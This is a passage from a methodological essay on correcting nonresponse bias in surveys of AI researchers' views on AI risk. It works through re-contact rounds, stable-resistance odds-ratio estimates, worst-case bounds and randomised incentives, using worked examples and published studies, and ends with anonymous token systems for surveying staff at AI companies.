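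However, people who sign letters tend to be outspoken, and outspoken people may answer more surveys whatever they believe. Imagine 10,000 researchers, half of them worried about AI. In each half, 10% are outspoken. Whatever their opinion, outspoken people answer surveys 30% of the time and everyone else 13.3% of the time. The 500 outspoken worriers sign the letter. Signatories then answer at more than twice the rate of everyone else (30% against about 14%). But half of the respondents are worried, just as in the population, so the survey is unbiased.

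A second letter could help to separate the effect of outspokenness from the effect of opinion. It might argue that talk of extinction is a distraction, or concern something unrelated, such as how conferences review papers. If signatories of the unrelated letter were twice as likely to answer the survey as other researchers, and signatories of the risk letters three times as likely, outspokenness could explain the factor of two, leaving a factor of 1.5 for opinion. This assumes that both letters attracted equally outspoken people, which is doubtful if one was more controversial.

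Signatories are also a small and unusual part of the worried group, most of whom probably signed nothing. Signatories' strong conviction may affect whether they answer a survey much more than mild worry affects whether others do, so the ratio among signatories is more likely to overstate the effect of opinion on response than to understate it.

False matches could also distort the comparison. If the team wrongly matched 1% of non-signatories to signatories with the same name, it would add about 180 false signatories to the 370 real ones. The false signatories would answer about as often as other non-signatories, which would hide part of any real difference in response rates between the two groups. The team would have to check employers as well as names, particularly for researchers with very common names.

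## When re-contacted people differ from those who never answer

Background data and public signatures can show which kinds of researchers are missing from a survey, but not what they would have answered. A re-contact round collects some of those answers, but most of the people approached will still not reply. To fill in their answers, the analyst must again assume that answers are missing at random (MAR), this time in the re-contact round.

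As Kopra and colleagues did with smoking, the analyst lets opinion affect who answers the first round but not who answers the re-contact round. Among people who ignored the first round and have the same background data, worried and unworried researchers must be equally likely to reply. If *X* is the background data and *Y* is the opinion, the assumption is

Pr(replies to re-contact | ignored first round, *X*, *Y*) = Pr(replies to re-contact | ignored first round, *X*)

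If this holds, re-contact respondents and final non-respondents with the same background data have the same mix of opinions.

*A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (Miao, Li and Sun, 2021) shows by counting unknowns that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose every researcher is either worried or unworried. The five unknowns are the share of worried people in the frame and the response rate of each group in the first round and in the re-contact round. But the survey supplies only four numbers, the counts of worried and unworried people who answered in each round. Assuming that both groups reply to the re-contact at the same rate removes one unknown, which makes the problem solvable. Other assumptions would fit the same four numbers, so the survey data can't be used to tell which is true.

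### Busy researchers and objectors

Imagine a survey that invites 100 researchers. Fifteen answer at once, and 40% of them are worried about AI risk. Another 60 are too busy to answer, and 35% of them are worried. The remaining 25 object to the survey, as Hubert Dreyfus did to Müller and Bostrom's, and only 5% of them are worried. The true share of worried researchers is

0.15 × 40 + 0.60 × 35 + 0.25 × 5 = 28%

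Now suppose a re-contact round reaches only busy people. The analyst takes them to represent all 85 who did not answer at first, and gets

0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 35 = 36%

The first round alone gave 40%, so the re-contact removes only about a third of the error. Persuading more busy people to reply does not help, because the estimate is still 36% even if all 60 reply and the response rate reaches 75%.

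A few replies from objectors would make the estimate much more accurate. If half of the busy people and a fifth of the objectors reply, the re-contact round brings in 30 busy people and five objectors. About 31% of these 35 people are worried, so the estimate falls to 32%, which removes about half of the remaining error.

The error left after a re-contact round follows the same kind of identity as the original bias. Let *C* be the average answer of re-contact respondents, *D* the average that final non-respondents would have given, and *u* the share of the frame who answered neither round. If the analyst fills in *C* for the final non-respondents, the error is

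*u*(*C* − *D*)

If all the busy people reply, the error is 0.25 × (35 − 5) = 7.5 points. Background data can reduce it only if they distinguish objectors from busy people, which a citation count does not do.

The example violates the assumption, called the continuum of resistance, that people who answer only after more effort resemble those who never answer. *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age* (Clarsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2021) credits Pace with proposing the underlying comparison of quick and slow respondents in 1939. Researchers still make this comparison. In *Assessing nonresponse bias in a 30-year study*, Gasper, Van de Kerckhove and colleagues (2026) compared the first fifth of American veterans to complete a health survey with the last fifth, and inferred that the survey may underestimate alcohol and drug dependence.

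The weak form of the assumption is that late respondents fall between early respondents and people who never answer, so their answers show the direction of the bias. The strong form is that late respondents are the same as people who never answer, so their answers also show its size. The invented researchers satisfy the weak form, since worry falls from 40% among early respondents to 35% among late respondents and 5% among those who never answer, but an analyst who relied on the strong form would be 7.5 points off.

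### A follow-up checked against election results

Voting has an official count, unlike opinions about AI risk. The American National Election Study (ANES) surveys citizens about each presidential election, and after the 2020 election its researchers mailed a short follow-up questionnaire to 8,000 addresses. DeBell's *Experimental Effects of Advance Postcards, Survey Title, Questionnaire Length, and Questionnaire Content* reports that half of the addresses belonged to people who had answered the main study and half to people or households that had not. The researchers enclosed $5 and sent up to six mailings, offering another $20 in the last two. They received 3,779 replies, a response rate of 48.3% after excluding undeliverable letters and similar cases.

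Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, separated people who replied to the first invitation from those who replied only to a second one, sent with a replacement questionnaire. Turnout was 87.9% in the first group and 81.9% in the second. Official turnout among all eligible voters was 66.4%, which implies that 42.4% of people who never answered had voted.

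Turnout was 6 points lower among second-contact respondents than among first-contact respondents, and almost 40 points lower still among people who never answered. Treating second-contact respondents as typical of everyone who had not replied to the first contact lowered the estimate from 86.2% for all respondents to 84.2%, which removed 2 points of an error of about 20. This method cannot bring the estimate below 81.9%, the turnout among second-contact respondents, because it averages that figure with the higher one for first-contact respondents.

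Also adjusting for age, gender, race, ethnicity and education lowered the estimate to 80.1%. An ordinary MAR adjustment for the same background data, which does not treat late respondents differently from other respondents, gave 80.6%, so almost all of the improvement came from the background data. Li and colleagues got close to the official figure only with a method that allows voting to affect who answers.

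Some of the gap may come from people who falsely claimed to have voted. If false claims raised respondents' reported turnout by 5 points, the implied turnout among people who never answered would be about 48% instead of 42%. That would still be far below the rate for second-contact respondents.

The two contacts also do not correspond exactly to a first round and a re-contact round, because half of the sample had already answered the main study. DeBell reports that 83% of those people answered the follow-up, compared with 34% of the people who had not answered before. The comparison still tests the key assumption that people who reply to the last approach represent those who never reply.

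Turnout might be an unusually hard case, since voting and answering a survey are both ways of taking part in public life. Vote choice is more like an opinion. Li and colleagues found that 41.6% of respondents who had voted chose Donald Trump, while his official share was 46.8%. Using second-contact respondents to stand in for people who never answered changed the estimate only to 41.7%, so the late replies did not reveal the 5-point error.

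The gap between respondents and non-respondents is larger than that error suggests. After weighting to match the population, about 45% of the sample never answered, and because few of them voted, they cast only about 29% of the votes. About 60% of those votes must have gone to Trump to bring his overall share up to 46.8%. Sampling error allows anything from roughly 53% to 66%, and if some respondents concealed a vote for Trump, the true gap is smaller. Even so, an opinion can differ sharply between respondents and non-respondents without differing between early and late respondents.

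### Other tests of the continuum of resistance

Lin and Schaeffer (1995), in *Using survey participants to estimate the impact of nonparticipation*, tested the continuum model on divorced parents in Wisconsin, using court records of how much child support people owed and paid. Parents who gave no interview were less likely to pay, and paid less on average, than those who took part. They also tested a rival model, which assumes that non-participants belong to distinct classes and uses similar classes of participants as stand-ins. They found that neither model detected the full extent of the bias.

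The class model describes the invented researchers better than a continuum does, because busy people and objectors stay away for different reasons. But the model needs some people from each class to answer, so that they can represent those who don't. If no objectors answer, asking people how busy they are will not make up for their absence.

In a study in the Dutch city of Leiden, late participants were a misleading guide to the people who refused. *A high response is not essential to prevent selection bias*, by Bootsma-van der Wiel, van Exel and colleagues, describes an attempt to recruit all 691 eligible residents who turned 85 between 1997 and 1999. Of these, 511 agreed by telephone. A nurse then visited the others at home, up to three times, and persuaded 88 more. She also asked the 92 who refused a few questions about their health, and 81 answered.

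Of the late participants, who joined after a visit, 40% described their health as poor, compared with 27% of the early participants, who had agreed by telephone. Only 21% of the refusers described their health as poor, although the continuum implies that they should have been at least as ill as the late participants. Some refusers may have claimed good health to excuse not taking part, but death records support their answers, since they survived as long as the early participants, while the late participants died sooner.

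Mood fit the continuum. The nurse judged that 4% of early participants, 14% of late participants and 28% of refusers were in a poor mood, though Bootsma-van der Wiel and colleagues acknowledge that disappointment at a refusal may have influenced her judgement. Late respondents can therefore be a good guide to people who never answer on some characteristics but not others, even within the same survey, so a successful test on smoking or hospital visits does not show that they are a good guide on opinions.

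*Examining the continuum of resistance model in two population-based screening studies* (Nilsson, Strömberg and colleagues, 2023) used Swedish registers covering everyone invited to be screened for heart or bowel disease. In the heart study, 39% of 14,064 people agreed after the first invitation, 10% agreed after one or two reminders, and 51% never took part. The table compares these results with those from Leiden and the American election. For the heart study, the "late" column gives people who needed two reminders. All figures are percentages, and "substitution" is the estimate that treats late respondents as typical of everyone who never answered.

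| | Early | Late | Never | All who took part | Substitution | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in 2020 (Li and colleagues) | 88 | 82 | 42 | 86 | 84 | 66 |
| Difficulty with daily activities (Bootsma-van der Wiel and colleagues) | 41 | 53 | 25 | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| Poor mood (Bootsma-van der Wiel and colleagues) | 4 | 14 | 28 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Low income, heart study (Nilsson and colleagues) | 23 | 28 | 41 | 24 | 26 | 32 |
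| Immigrants, heart study (Nilsson and colleagues) | 16 | 22 | 27 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| Men, bowel study by colonoscopy (Nilsson and colleagues) | 50 | 55 | 49 | 52 | 54 | 50 |

Substitution brings the estimate closer to the truth in four of the six rows, but removes most of the error only for mood. It makes the estimate worse in the other two rows, because late respondents and people who never answered differ from early respondents in opposite directions.

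Nilsson and colleagues also tried extending the trend. They plotted the average answer so far against the share of people who had taken part so far, drew a straight line through the points, and read off the value at 100% participation. This came closer than substitution for income and immigration in the heart study. For men in the colonoscopy study it gave 61%, when the true figure was 50%. For the American turnout figures it gives roughly 80%, still about 14 points too high. In the example with 100 researchers, it gives 34% even if every busy person replies, because a straight line from 40% through the busy people misses the drop among objectors.

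Early and late respondents can give similar answers even when people who never reply differ from both. Clarsen and colleagues divided 15,945 respondents to an online health survey in Hordaland, Norway, into those who replied within a week, after one reminder and after two. Across ten measures of health and behaviour, the largest difference between these groups was 2.6 percentage points. But 59% of the people invited never replied, and earlier research in the same county had found substantially more illness among non-respondents. Among respondents, 52% had higher education, compared with 35% of the county's residents.

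The same problem arises with opinions about AI. *Mapping the Evolving AI Preferences and Care Needs in Orthopedic Transitional Care*, a 2026 survey of patients, found that 80.3% of both early and late respondents were willing to use AI. A similar match in the AI Impacts data would be just as inconclusive about people who never answered.

People who refuse may also differ from people who never reply. *The Effect of Low Survey Response Rates on Estimates of Alcohol Consumption* reports that, in a New Zealand survey of drinking, late respondents had similar background characteristics to people who could not be reached or never replied, while people who refused were more like early respondents. This supports distinguishing busy people from objectors, but it doesn't establish what objectors generally think.

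### Whether worry about AI is more like smoking or voting

In Finland, hospital records suggested that people who answered after re-contact resembled those who never answered at least roughly, and far more closely than the original participants did. In the American election study, the people who replied last were almost as unrepresentative as those who replied first. Re-contacting AI researchers would be useful if those who answer late are about as worried about AI as those who never answer, as seemed to be the case for smoking in Finland. If late respondents are instead almost as unrepresentative as early ones, as with voting in the American study, re-contact could leave most of the bias in place.

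Even for smoking, the pattern that seemed to appear in Finland does not always hold. *Characteristics and outcomes of patients who did not respond* describes re-contacting 123 spine surgery patients who had not answered a follow-up questionnaire. The surgery registry already held their smoking status. Of the 64 who then replied, 20% smoked, compared with 38% of the 59 who still did not. The groups are small, but a difference in this direction would make a re-contact estimate of smoking too low.

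There are good reasons to expect AI surveys to resemble the Finnish case. Most of the researchers invited in 2023 never opened the questionnaire, and the invitation did not mention risk. Many probably missed the email or had no time, and a later attempt could reach them whatever they think about extinction. Worry about AI, unlike voting, is not a form of participation, so someone can consider extinction likely and still dislike filling in forms.

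But unlike the Finnish letter, an email that asks AI researchers to take the same survey again doesn't remove any obstacle to answering. A researcher who skipped the first round because she found the questions biased will skip the second for the same reason. By the time of a re-contact, more people would also know the sponsor's name and the published results.

DeBell's experiment is some evidence against this worry. The researchers randomly included or left out political questions on a one-page version of the election follow-up. Among people who had not answered the main study, 36.9% replied to the political version and 36.8% to the non-political one. So an unwelcome subject need not lower the response rate, even among reluctant people. However, the political questions could have changed who replied without changing how many did, and few Americans object to election questions the way Dreyfus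 objected to his questionnaire.

A failure of the assumption would cause a larger error in AI surveys because their response rates are low. If 15% of researchers answer the first round and a re-contact reaches the 2012 Finnish survey's rate of 14% of the rest, 73% of the frame will have answered neither. In the Finnish survey, that share was 36%. The same gap between re-contact respondents and final non-respondents would therefore cause an error about twice as large in the AI survey.

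Suppose 58% of the new respondents in a re-contact round give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the same share as in the first round of 2023. The median for the whole frame would still be below the published 5% if the share among final non-respondents were more than about 11 points lower (8 ÷ 0.73), compared with 9.4 points before the re-contact. The new answers would make such a gap less plausible if the re-contact had reached some objectors, but would hardly do so if it had reached only busy people. The implied gap in support for Trump was about 18 points, larger than either threshold.

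In AI risk surveys, the assumption probably fails in much the same way as in the voting case, but with a smaller error than for turnout. How much smaller depends mainly on the number of objectors. The example's 25% share of objectors is invented. AI Impacts' guess about refusals puts them at 8.5% of the frame, and the actual proportion in its small poll puts them at about 14%. If objectors were 30 points less likely to be worried than busy people, a re-contact that missed them all would overestimate worry by 2.6 points with the 8.5% share and by just over 4 points with the 14% share.

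These figures assume that the objectors are sceptics of AI risk, as the few known refusals suggest. Very worried researchers might also refuse, perhaps because they distrust surveys that reduce extinction to a percentage. If many did, a re-contact could underestimate worry, and its respondents' answers would not reveal the error, just as the late participants in Leiden did not reveal that the refusers were in good health.

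## Estimates that let opinion affect who answers

If opinion affects who replies to a re-contact, the re-contact method gives a wrong estimate, and analysts cannot detect the error from the replies. Three approaches avoid assuming that opinion has no effect. Worst-case bounds allow the missing answers to be anything. Stable resistance assumes that opinion changes the odds of answering by the same factor at both contacts. With randomised incentives, researchers randomly assign people different rewards for answering, to see whether the answers change when more people take part.

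An invented survey shows how the first two work. A team asks 9,400 researchers whether they are worried about AI risk, then re-contacts those who do not answer.

| | Worried | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first round | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Answered the re-contact | 400 | 750 | 1,150 |
| Answered neither | ? | ? | 6,650 |

In the first round, 37.5% of respondents are worried, compared with 34.8% of re-contact respondents. The re-contact method applies 34.8% to all 7,800 people who ignored the first round, which gives an estimate of 35.2% for the whole frame.

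### Worst-case bounds

If none of the 6,650 final non-respondents are worried, the share for the frame is 1,000 ÷ 9,400, or 10.6%. If all of them are, it is 7,650 ÷ 9,400, or 81.4%. The true share has to lie between these two figures, which are 71 points apart because 71% of the frame answered neither round.

The same calculation for the 2023 AI Impacts survey gives even wider bounds. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. With a response rate of 15%, the share in the whole sampling frame could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. The range is too wide to show whether these researchers are a minority, but it rules out a share below one in 20, because the lower bound counts only people who gave that answer.

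Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, narrow the bounds by following up a sample of the people whose answers are missing. They developed the method for experiments, but the arithmetic also works for surveys. Suppose the team picks 500 of the 7,800 people at random, persuades 350 of them to answer, and finds that 105 (30%) are worried. The 350 stand for 70% of the 7,800, so only the views of the other 30%, about a quarter of the frame, remain unknown. The bounds become 24% and 49%, before any allowance for sampling error. Getting most of a small random sample to answer narrows the bounds far more than getting 15% of everyone to answer.

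### How equal odds ratios supply the missing equation

The analyst needs an assumption to get a single figure instead of a range, because the survey provides only four numbers (600, 1,000, 400 and 750) for five unknowns: the share of researchers who are worried and two response rates for each group.

Miao and colleagues derive this equation from the odds of answering, which are the number of people who answer divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio is the odds for worried researchers divided by the odds for unworried ones. A ratio of 1 means that opinion makes no difference to who answers. Stable resistance is the assumption that this ratio is the same at both contacts, though overall response rates may change.

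Let *w* be the number of worried people among the final non-respondents. In the first round, 600 worried researchers answered and 400 + *w* did not, while 1,000 unworried researchers answered and 750 + (6,650 − *w*), or 7,400 − *w*, did not. The odds ratio is

600(7,400 − *w*) / [1,000(400 + *w*)]

In the re-contact round, 400 worried researchers answered and *w* did not, while 750 unworried researchers answered and 6,650 − *w* did not. The odds ratio is

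400(6,650 − *w*) / (750*w*)

Setting the two equal, cross-multiplying and dividing both sides by 50,000 gives

9*w*(7,400 − *w*) = 8(400 + *w*)(6,650 − *w*)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

66,600*w* − 9*w*² = 21,280,000 + 50,000*w* − 8*w*²

and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation:

*w*² − 16,600*w* + 21,280,000 = 0

*w* = (16,600 ± √(16,600² − 4 × 21,280,000)) / 2 = (16,600 ± 13,800) / 2

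The solutions are 1,400 and 15,200. The second is impossible because there are only 6,650 final non-respondents. Miao and colleagues prove that under stable resistance, at most one solution is valid.

With *w* = 1,400, the frame contains 600 + 400 + 1,400 = 2,400 worried researchers, or 25.5%. The odds ratio is 2 in both rounds. In the first round, for example, the odds of answering are 600 to 1,800 for worried researchers and 1,000 to 6,000 for the others.

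This estimate is almost 10 points below the re-contact method's 35.2%. If worried people have twice the odds of answering the re-contact, they are overrepresented among those who answer it. The ratio of worried to unworried people is 400 to 750 among re-contact respondents and half that, 1,400 to 5,250, among final non-respondents.

Li and colleagues prefer the odds ratio partly for convenience, because it guarantees a unique solution and is easier to interpret. They note that an analyst could instead assume that the ratio of the two groups' response *rates* stays the same. In this example, that assumption gives 26.6%, so the choice makes little difference. With background data, the analyst makes the odds-ratio assumption separately for people with the same background, and the effect of the background itself may change between contacts.

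### Twenty answers can change the result

The estimate of 25.5% is very sensitive to chance. If 420 of the 1,150 re-contact respondents were worried instead of 400, the same equation would give 32%, and if 380 were, it would give 21%. A count like this has a standard deviation of about 16, so it would shift by 20 or more in either direction by chance in roughly one survey in five.

A shift of two standard deviations, or 32 answers, gives a range from 19% to 38%. The top of that range is about the same as the uncorrected first-round figure. The range is this wide because the whole correction depends on the fall from 37.5% to 34.8% between the rounds. That 2.7-point fall has a standard error of 1.9 points, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

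Quadrupling the size of the survey would halve the standard error, but the team would have to invite 37,600 researchers, about twice as many as AI Impacts reached in 2023.

Comparing the rounds also tests whether answers are missing at random (MAR). If opinion doesn't affect who answers in either round, both odds ratios are 1, so stable resistance holds automatically. Miao and colleagues point out that the test is therefore valid even if stable resistance would otherwise be false. A clear difference between the rounds would be evidence against MAR. Finding no clear difference, as in this example, is weak evidence for MAR, since people with a certain opinion may be equally scarce in both rounds.

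### How close the method came to official turnout

Li and colleagues applied several estimation techniques that assume stable resistance to the follow-up of the 2020 American election study. Official turnout in that election was 66.4%, while respondents' reported turnout was 86.2%.

| Method | Estimated turnout | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Background data only (MAR) | 80.6% | 77.9–83.3% |
| Stable resistance, weighting | 66.5% | 54.8–78.1% |
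| Stable resistance, weighting and imputation combined | 65.9% | 52.8–79.0% |
| Stable resistance, imputation | 61.1% | 47.0–75.3% |
| Stable resistance, counts alone, no background data | 63.8% | 50.7–76.9% |

The "counts alone" row uses the same kind of equation as the invented survey. All four stable-resistance estimates are much closer to the truth than those from any method that treats late respondents as typical of people who never answered. This result is the best evidence so far that the approach can work when opinion or behaviour strongly affects who answers.

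The 66.5% estimate is within a tenth of a point of the official figure partly by luck, though. Its interval is 23 points wide, and another calculation without background data gave 72.9%. Even a perfect correction for non-response should be somewhat above the official figure, because some respondents probably said they had voted when they had not.

The method improved the estimate of vote choice much less. Stable resistance raised the estimate of Donald Trump's share only from 41.6% to 42.8%, with an interval from 36.3% to 49.3%, while the official share was 46.8%. First-contact and second-contact respondents had voted in almost the same way, so the method had almost no trend to extend. Similarly, if researchers worried about AI are about as common among late respondents as among early ones, stable resistance will barely change the published figures, even if they are biased.

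Miao and colleagues themselves applied the method to an American survey of household spending, but there is no official figure to check their result against. Households that took more attempts to reach spent more on housing, and the method raised the estimate of typical housing expenditure by about 9%. The intervals were narrow partly because 54% of households had answered.

#### What happens if the odds ratios differ

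Li and colleagues also tested how much their result depends on the two odds ratios being equal. They let the log odds ratio differ between contacts by up to 0.5 in either direction, so one ratio could be up to 1.65 times the other. They report that moderate differences did not change the estimates dramatically, that estimated turnout stayed below the uncorrected 86.2%, and that voters still appeared more willing to answer than non-voters.

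These findings support the direction of the correction but are weaker evidence for its size, since an estimate of 80% would also be below 86.2%. In a rough calculation from the published figures, the counts-alone estimate would fall from 64% to about 59% if the second odds ratio were 1.2 times the first, and rise to about 72% if the first were 1.2 times the second.

The estimate from the invented AI survey is more sensitive to the same two changes, which move it from 25.5% to 19% or 43%. In the second case, the equation implies that worried researchers are *less* likely to answer than the others. This is because the AI survey has a smaller difference between rounds, and 71% of its frame never answered, compared with about 45% in the election study after weighting.

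### When stable resistance fails

Researchers cannot test stable resistance with a survey's own data, and Li and colleagues warn that it can be a strong assumption. A reviewer of their paper suggested that it could fail if some people always answer the first request, because the people left for the second contact are then a different population.

Such a group plausibly exists among AI researchers, because people who work on AI safety are often enthusiastic about the AI Impacts survey. Suppose 300 of the 9,400 researchers are all worried and always answer at once. Of the other 9,100, 30% are worried, so the true share of worried researchers is 32%. Opinion has no effect on whether these 9,100 answer. In the first round 14% of them respond, and 12% of the rest respond to the re-contact.

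In the first round, 682 of 1,574 respondents (43%) are then worried, compared with 282 of 939 (30%) in the re-contact. Under stable resistance, this steep fall implies that worried researchers have almost 10 times the odds of answering that other researchers have, and the estimated share who are worried is 13%. The simpler re-contact method gives the correct 32%, because opinion has no effect on who answers in the second round.

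Li and colleagues write that stable resistance can still be a good approximation if few people always answer. In this example, people who always answer are only 3% of the frame but 19% of first-round respondents, because the response rate is low. An analyst could reduce the problem by using publication records to identify safety researchers and estimating their views separately.

A mixture of busy people and objectors also breaks the assumption. In the earlier example of 100 researchers, the true share of worried people was 28%. If the re-contact reaches half of the busy people and no objectors, stable resistance gives 29% and the re-contact method gives 36%. If it reaches all the busy people and no objectors, they give 34% and 36%. If it reaches half of the busy people and a fifth of the objectors, they give 25% and 32%. Stable resistance is closer each time, though only slightly in the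 last case. But its estimate is too high in the first two cases and too low in the third, and the analyst would not know which case applied.

The effect of opinion on who answers can also change between contacts. Li and colleagues mention shifts in people's interest in politics or in the political climate, and long gaps between contacts, as possible causes. For AI researchers, a prominent warning about extinction or news coverage of the survey's earlier results could make the topic more salient before the second email arrives. Opinion might then affect the second response more strongly than the first. In that case, assuming stable resistance would overestimate the share of worried researchers if worried people are more willing to answer.

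A survey team can cause the same problem by improving its second approach. A larger payment or a shorter questionnaire may win over people who dislike the topic. That is usually the purpose of a re-contact round, but it weakens the effect of opinion on who answers, so the two odds ratios are no longer equal. Stable resistance is most plausible if the second email closely resembles the first and follows soon after, as AI Impacts' reminders did, but such an email is poorly suited to persuading objectors. A team that changes its approach can't rely on stable resistance to correct for the objectors it still misses.

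### Offering incentives at random

A team can randomly choose who gets a larger reward instead of comparing early and late answers. The groups then hold the same views on average before anyone responds. If the group with the larger reward responds more often and gives different answers, willingness to respond is probably related to the answers.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, tested this in Norway, where official records show what non-participants would have reported about their work. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults to a survey about the COVID-19 lockdown, 92% of them online. The online survey randomly varied the chance of winning a prepaid card worth 1,000 kroner (about $110) for taking part. Participation was 45.7% among people offered no chance of a card, 47.5% among those offered a 1% or 5% chance, and 51.6% among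 those offered a 7% or 10% chance.

The share of participants who had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown also rose, from 7.5% without an incentive to 10.4% in the group with the highest chance of a card. Of every 1,000 people invited without an incentive, 457 took part, of whom about 34 had applied for benefits. With the highest incentive, 516 took part, of whom about 54 had applied. The 59 extra participants therefore included about 20 applicants, or a third. This assumes that the incentive puts nobody off and does not change what people say.

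#### More participants, more bias

The records showed that the incentive made some estimates worse. Estimated average earnings before the lockdown were 18% too high among participants without an incentive and 30% too high among those with the high incentive. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status did not solve the problem. In the high-incentive group, it increased the error in the estimated share of people who had lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

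Dutz and colleagues then estimated the share of all adults who had been employed before the lockdown. The true figure was 57%. Worst-case bounds ran from 30% to 83%, and using the randomly assigned incentives narrowed them only to 34–83%. Two standard models gave 77% and 83% by taking the trend between people who answered without an incentive and people who needed one, and extending it to people who did not answer.

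These models failed because the incentive and the reminders brought in different kinds of people. About 65% of those who answered early without an incentive had been employed before the lockdown. The estimate was 92% for people persuaded by the incentive, though with a wide margin of error, and 55% for people who answered only after a late reminder. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some non-participants, who tended to have jobs, had seen the invitation and decided that it wasn't worth their time, while others, who tended not to have jobs, had never seen it.

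Judging by the overall figures, about 50% of non-participants were employed, so the people who needed a reminder represented them much better than the people who needed money did. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a correction that uses only ordinary early and late responses, without random incentives. This correction would have moved the Norwegian estimate in the right direction, but it would be misleading wherever the remaining non-respondents are mostly people who saw the invitation and refused.

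Dutz and colleagues built a model with both kinds of non-participant. To get useful bounds, they had to assume that 40% of the people invited never saw the invitation, a figure they chose after consulting Statistics Norway's survey staff. One version gave bounds that contained the true value for five of the six outcomes they examined. A narrower version put average monthly earnings before the lockdown at $4,171 to $4,376, but the true figure was $3,096. That range was closer than the older models' estimates, though even its lower end was about 35% too high.

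The two kinds of non-participant resemble the busy researchers and the objectors in AI surveys, though a reminder or $100 would not resolve an objection to the questions themselves. The model also assumes that people's answers stay the same during the survey, which Dutz and colleagues consider less plausible for attitudes and beliefs than for facts such as past earnings.

#### Conditions for a useful incentive

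*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) gives a general method for using such experiments. A *randomised response instrument* is a feature, such as a payment, that a survey team assigns by chance and that affects whether people respond but not what they think. The method finds weights that allow opinion to affect response and that make the average opinion equal in the groups with and without the payment, as it must be in the full population.

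The mathematics is very close to that of stable resistance. With two randomly assigned groups, there are again five unknowns (the true share of worried people and two response rates in each group) and four observed numbers. Bailey gets the fifth equation by assuming that the payment does not interact with opinion, which in his model means that the odds ratio is the same with and without the payment. A payment that mainly attracts unworried researchers would violate this assumption. Bailey warns that an instrument that brought in only supporters of Joe Biden could lead analysts to conclude that the original survey had underestimated Biden's support.

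In a 2019 survey of American adults, Bailey's method estimated lower turnout than conventional weighting did, and put support for Trump in the Midwest 10 points higher. Unlike the Norwegian study, the survey had no records to show which estimate of Trump's support was right. Bailey recommends reporting both estimates with their assumptions, because a difference between them may come from non-response bias or from a flawed instrument.

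The instrument also has to change the response rate. If the paid and unpaid groups respond at the same rate and give the same answers, their equations are identical, and the data fit any odds ratio, including 1. Li and colleagues could not use this approach in the election study because postcards, titles and visible cash had little effect on response. Katja Grace's $100 offer would not help either if, as she recalls, it did not raise the response rate.

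Even when a payment raises the response rate, the groups must be large to give a precise estimate. Suppose a team writes to 1,000 researchers without offering money, and 100 answer, 40 of them worried. It offers $50 to another 1,000, and 150 answer, 55 of them worried. The payment has brought in 50 extra people, of whom 15, or 30%, are worried, but the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 60%. Bailey's assumption then implies that only 13% of all the researchers are worried, far below the share in any group that answered, so most of the correction comes from the assumption. To estimate the views of the extra respondents to within about 10 points, the team would need around 10,000 people in each group, and AI Impacts' entire 2023 frame was too small to supply both groups.

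## Surveys of staff at AI companies

Staff at AI companies work with models that nobody outside has seen, but many of these staff are missing from lists of published authors. Even among authors, those in industry were less likely than academics to answer AI Impacts' 2023 survey. A survey of company staff could fill this gap, but it is harder to run than a survey of authors, and re-contacting non-respondents is even harder.

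### What makes staff harder to survey

AI companies do not publish lists of their staff. An outside team can collect names from papers and networking sites, but this favours people with a public profile, and the team won't know how many people it has missed, so it cannot calculate a response rate. The employer has the best sampling frame, a complete list of staff with each person's team and seniority, but it is also the organisation that staff may least want to criticise.

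Staff also have duties of confidentiality, which can cover survey answers as well as documents. If everyone who had used an unreleased model gave very short timelines, a competitor could learn something from those answers alone. The people with the most relevant knowledge may therefore be the least free to answer, which would make their answers missing not at random (MNAR).

Staff also have financial reasons to stay silent. The Information reports that OpenAI faced criticism in May 2024 for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped the policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even without such agreements, employees who own shares in their company have a reason not to say that its products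 are dangerous.

Many insiders who speak up do so anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, tracked 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, these cases outnumbered all the named ones it had documented over almost a decade. AIWI chose which cases to include, so they do not show how common such concerns are, but they suggest that a survey asking for names would lose some of the people with the most to report.

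Removing names may not keep answers anonymous in a small team. Suppose the 40 members of a team report their gender, one of four levels of seniority and one of three ranges for length of service. That makes 24 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average, so a manager could often work out who gave which answers.

### Why anonymity gets in the way of re-contact

People are more likely to answer honestly if nobody can trace their answers. But to re-contact non-respondents, a survey team has to know who they are. If it keeps no record of who has answered, it has to send reminders to everyone, and it cannot tell whether a late reply comes from someone who refused the first request or someone who never saw it.

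A token system can resolve much of this conflict by keeping two separate files. For example, an outside organisation surveying a company's 400 researchers could send each of them a random code, or token. The first file lists the names, the codes and whether each code has been used. The second contains the answers. When a researcher submits the questionnaire, the software marks her code as used in the first file and saves her answers in the second with only a label for the round, leaving out the code and the time.

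After the first round, the first file shows that 160 people have answered and 240 have not. The organisation writes to the 240, and 60 of them reply. The second file then contains 160 answers labelled "first round" and 60 labelled "re-contact". Suppose 24 people in the first group (15%) and 15 in the second (25%) say they would hesitate to report a safety concern. If the re-contact respondents represent all 240, the estimate for the company is

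(24 + 0.25 × 240) / 400 = 21%

Nobody needs to know which 39 people gave that answer. Worst-case bounds and the stable-resistance method also work with tokens because they need only the counts from each round.

The organisation gives up the link between each person's answers and the employer's background data. It can recover a little of this by adding a broad label to each code, such as "research" or "engineering", and saving that label with the answers. The groups must be large, because if only one engineer replies to the re-contact, the label identifies her.

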